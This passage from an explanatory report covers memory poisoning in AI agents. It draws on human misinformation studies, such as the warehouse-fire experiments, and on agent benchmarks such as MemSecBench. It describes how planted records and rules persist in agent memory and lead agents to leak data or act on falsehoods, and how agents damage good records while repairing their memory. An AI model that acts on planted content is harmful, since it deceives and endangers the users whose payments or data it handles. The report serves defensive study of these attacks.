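| Retrieval | The search returns both account numbers and any special rules for this supplier | Conditional rules often got past the checks at writing | More text to read |
| Use | Software allows payments only to a confirmed account | No check at writing stopped every attack | A late payment if confirmation is still missing |

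The request to the clerk should give both account numbers and explain that the new one came from an unconfirmed email. Specific warnings seem to work better on people than general ones, and a clerk who sees the same vague warning on every invoice may stop reading it. A second email with the same account number should not count as confirmation, because it may come from the same person. Ordinary software should make the final check, since a model might overlook a label or follow a planted exception.

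Rejecting suspicious changes automatically would be much more disruptive. In a hypothetical year, the company receives 190 genuine requests to change an account and 10 false ones. The consistency check reduced planted answers from direct falsehoods by about 90%, so it might reject 90% of the false requests. It might also reject 90% of the genuine ones, because they too share words with the old record and contain a different number. At those rates, the company would accept one false request and reject about 171 genuine ones.

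If a clerk instead called the supplier about every changed account, the calls would take about 33 hours a year at ten minutes each. If the clerk couldn't reach 5% of them, about ten genuine changes would have to wait. No false request would succeed as long as every call reached the real supplier.

Whether a check like this is worthwhile depends on the fact. Let p be the chance that an update is false, L the loss if the agent acts on it, and c the cost of checking, including delays to genuine updates. If the check reliably exposes falsehoods, it pays for itself when

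p × L > c

With p = 0.05 and a payment of $20,000, the expected loss is $1,000, far more than a phone call costs. If the email had contained only the supplier's preference for PDF invoices, a mistake might cost a few dollars, and the agent could save the preference without asking anyone.

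## Correcting a false fact that is already stored

Suppose the clerk never called the supplier, the company paid a fraudster, and someone now has to remove the false account number from the agent's memory. With people, a correction often isn't enough, because false information can keep affecting their reasoning even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

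### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave students a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. According to an early report, a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders. A later report corrected this, stating that the closet had been empty. The students then answered questions that the reports left open, such as what could have caused the explosions.

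In the first experiment, with 61 students, those who read the correction drew an average of 3.40 conclusions consistent with the paint and gas, while those who never read it drew 3.88. The difference was not reliable, even though 80% of the corrected group remembered the correction. A third group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this too, but they drew an average of only 1.13 such conclusions. The paint therefore kept its influence when it could explain the fire, but merely mentioning it was not enough.

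If people keep using a false detail because their account of the event needs a cause, another cause should help. The second experiment tested this with 81 students:

| What the students read | Conclusions fitting paint and gas | Conclusions fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| The same, then a correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
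| The same, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| An empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

Students who never read about paint in the closet averaged 2.10 conclusions. Those who read only the correction averaged 2.04 more than that, and those who read the correction with an alternative cause averaged only 0.50 more. However, the students who had the alternative still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as the others, without adding that it was wrong. The alternative mostly changed how they explained the fire and did not remove the false detail from memory.

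Johnson and Seifert reported in 1994 that people who received a correction immediately drew as many false conclusions as people who received it later. This suggests that a correction can fail even when it comes before people have had time to draw conclusions from the falsehood.

How often people use a corrected detail also depends on the question and the story. When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the students in the first experiment blamed the paint and gas. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 50–81% of people who read about the warehouse fire acknowledged the correction but still used the false detail at least once, depending on how the researchers had explained the error. For a story about a van crash, the range was 18–25%.

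Corrections can also wear off. A message from a distrusted source sometimes becomes more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget why they doubted the message before they forget the message itself. *Memory suggestibility as an example of the sleeper effect* (Underwood and Pezdek, 1998) applied this idea to misinformation about events, which can gain influence once people no longer connect it with its distrusted source. The same could happen to an agent if memory consolidation kept a claim but dropped the note discrediting it.

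### Three kinds of repair

An agent's memory allows repairs that are impossible in a person's. Suppose the store contains the false record that Dana is an administrator.

**Adding a correction** leaves the false record in place and stores a second one with her true access level. This preserves the history, but it works only if the search returns both records. Suppose a search finds the false record for 90% of relevant requests and also finds the correction in 70% of those cases. The model then receives only the false record for 27% of relevant requests (0.9 × 0.3).

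**Replacing the record** changes "administrator" to "read-only". The model no longer has to choose between two versions, and it has a true answer to use, much as the students had with arson. But the replacement doesn't correct other records that the agent derived from the false one.

**Deleting the record and everything derived from it** is the most thorough repair. But it can leave a gap, so the agent may guess Dana's access level or save the falsehood again the next time it reads the same document. If the true fact is known, someone should add it after the deletion.

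Finding everything derived from a record is difficult. Suppose the agent used the false record in three ways before anyone noticed:

- It wrote a weekly summary that lists Dana among the team's administrators.
- It planned for Dana to run a script on Friday that deletes old customer records.
- It told the agent that handles new accounts about her access, and that agent saved the claim in its own store.

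Deleting the original record changes none of these. A search for Dana's access level would probably find the summary but could miss the plan, which doesn't mention her access. The next consolidation could also recreate the deleted record from the summary.

Depending on the store's design, less obvious traces of a false record can remain after it is deleted. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that A-MEM compares each new note with five related ones and can change the related notes' links and descriptions. Deleting a false note would not necessarily undo those changes. Hermes's built-in memory loads a fixed copy of the store when a session begins, so a record deleted during the session stays in the model's context until the next session.

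A memory system could make repairs easier by saving a list of source records with every summary, plan and message. Software could then use these lists to trace everything derived from the false record and mark it for review. Rewriting a marked summary from the remaining records would be better than deleting it automatically, because a summary with one false statement may also contain nine true ones. Other agents would also need notice of the correction. Repairing memory would not bring back customer records that Dana had already deleted.

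### Agents that repair their own memory

Chen and colleagues tested how well agents repair their memory after an attack. Their test suite, MemSecBench, has 310 cases about programming and science, daily life, and office work. They ran each case on 24 combinations of two agent systems, four memory stores and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). In each run, the agent first met the planted content during an ordinary task. The researchers then made two copies of the memory store. They used one to test whether a later task would trigger the planted content, and the other to test whether the agent could repair its memory.

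On average, the planted content stayed in the agent's memory in 84.2% of runs. The agent retrieved it in 76.1% and followed it in 53.7%, and the attack caused the intended harm, such as a data leak, in 50.3%. The storage rate is high partly because of the test design. In one published case, the user asks the agent to save the harmful rule from a document.

The largest drop came between retrieving the content and following it. People can also remember a false detail without relying on it. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (Xie, 2026) reanalysed data from 275 mock jurors and found that false details from a scripted deliberation affected the jurors' memory of the trial more clearly than their judgments about the case.

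For the repair, the agent received a general request to check its memory against trustworthy documents and to correct or delete only what was unsafe. Nobody told it which record was false. The outcomes, as shares of the runs in which the planted content had persisted, were:

- 56.1% removed or neutralised the planted content and kept all the good records
- 30.2% removed or neutralised it but lost at least one good record
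- 6.4% kept the good records but left the planted content in place
- 7.3% failed in both ways

Agents thus damaged good memories more often than they failed to remove the planted one. Checking only whether the planted content was gone would have given a success rate of 86.3%. Losing even one good memory counted as a failure, which is a strict standard.

Resisting an attack and recovering from it turned out to be separate abilities. The table averages the published results over the three models.

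| Memory store | OpenClaw: attack succeeded | OpenClaw: full repair | Hermes: attack succeeded | Hermes: full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 52% | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 62% | 57% | 51% |
| Mem0 with linked entities | 43% | 60% | 55% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 50% | 90% | 48% | 31% |

A-MEM's repair rate ranged from the best to the worst depending on the agent system, although its attack rate barely changed. This may be partly because each agent system connects to A-MEM through its own software. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination and used a language model to judge most outcomes. The model's judgments matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

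MemSecBench can't show whether deleting, rewriting or explicitly invalidating planted content works best, because all three counted as success. Many cases also involve planted rules rather than facts. More importantly, no agent went on to do the later task with its repaired memory, so the test doesn't show whether the falsehood still affected the agent's behaviour. It covers only what remained in the parts of the store that the researchers could inspect.

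### Removing the planted record by hand

Gao and colleagues withheld planted records that had produced a false answer and measured how often the answer became correct. It did so in 95.7% of cases where a single record stated the falsehood, and in 92.2% of cases where a record applied only under a later condition. When several records implied the falsehood together, withholding all of them corrected the answer in 88.9% of cases.

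This is good evidence that the planted records caused the false answers, and that withholding them mostly removes their effect. But a real repair is harder. The researchers knew exactly which records to withhold, whereas an agent has to find them. They also withheld the records from only one answer and left the store unchanged, so they did not test whether a copy in a summary would turn up later. And the true information was still available, because every case began with correct background notes. An agent that had never stored Dana's real access level would have no correct record to use once the false ones were gone.

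If an agent found every planted record and copy in 60% of cases (a hypothetical figure) and then answered correctly in 92% of those cases, its overall success rate would be only 55% (0.6 × 0.92).

### False claims that outlast their source

When agents share information, copies of a false fact can exist outside the store someone is trying to correct. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in small simulated networks, usually with one agent that promoted a false claim and five that were not instructed to favour it. Each of the 540 invented claims placed something in a group it did not belong to.

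In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a shared collection of web pages, read messages from their neighbours and consulted their private memories. They then accepted the claim, rejected it or said they were uncertain, and updated their memories. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round.

When asked about the claims without any of this material, the ten models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a network, average acceptance ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.5 at 50.4%. The original web pages never mentioned the invented things, so the agents had little besides their general knowledge to check the false articles against.

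To test whether the claim would persist without its promoter, Yu and colleagues ran two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and withdrew the promoter after the fifth round. They left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Keeping the promoter active would have added at most 2.6 points.

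They also compared four countermeasures. The baseline matches the results for Qwen3-8B, so that is apparently the model they used.

| Countermeasure | Agents accepting the claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Reminder to think independently, from the start | 79.7% |
| "Official" labels on the original web pages, from the start | 83.4% |
| Articles refuting the claim, from round six | 57.1% |
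| A correction sent to every agent, from round six | 27.8% |

The specific corrections worked much better than the general precautions, as specific warnings do in people. The labels could hardly have helped, because the pages they marked did not mention the false claim. The direct correction may have worked better than the articles only because every agent received it, whereas a refuting article had to compete for three places in the search results with up to about 30 articles that supported the claim.

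Even after the direct correction, an average of 1.4 of the five agents accepted the falsehood. This resembles continued influence, but the agents could keep finding new support for the claim because the false articles were still online and their memories were intact. In the warehouse experiments, by contrast, nobody repeated the story about the paint after correcting it. Yu and colleagues did not test removing the articles or cleaning the memories, which would have shown how much of the remaining acceptance depended on them.

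### Continued influence or incomplete deletion?

So far, the evidence mostly suggests that false facts persist because they weren't fully deleted. False answers usually disappeared when Gao and colleagues withheld the planted records, and false claims persisted in the networks where the articles and memories remained. We would expect this, because a falsehood that isn't in the model's weights can affect it only through text it reads. Once the record, its copies and everything derived from it are gone, including from the current session and from other agents, the model is in the same position as one that never encountered the falsehood, which isn't possible for a person.

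A model that reads a correction alongside the false record could still show something closer to the human effect. Some earlier results suggest this, such as the small model that identified 61 as the right answer to an arithmetic problem and then answered 122. But the models in Kwon's study rarely granted access when the false record itself included a statement that nobody had verified it. Neither result involved an explicit correction.

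Kwon's requests also depended directly on Alice's access level, whereas in people the effect appears mainly in indirect conclusions. Suppose an agent reads that Dana is an administrator and then reads that this was a mistake. It correctly answers "read-only" when asked about her access, but when asked how some customer records might have disappeared, it suggests that Dana deleted them. This would be continued influence in the human sense if the agent blamed Dana more often than an otherwise identical agent that had never read the false claim. The parallel with the warehouse fire would be even closer if reading that a faulty backup job had removed the records made the agent stop blaming her.
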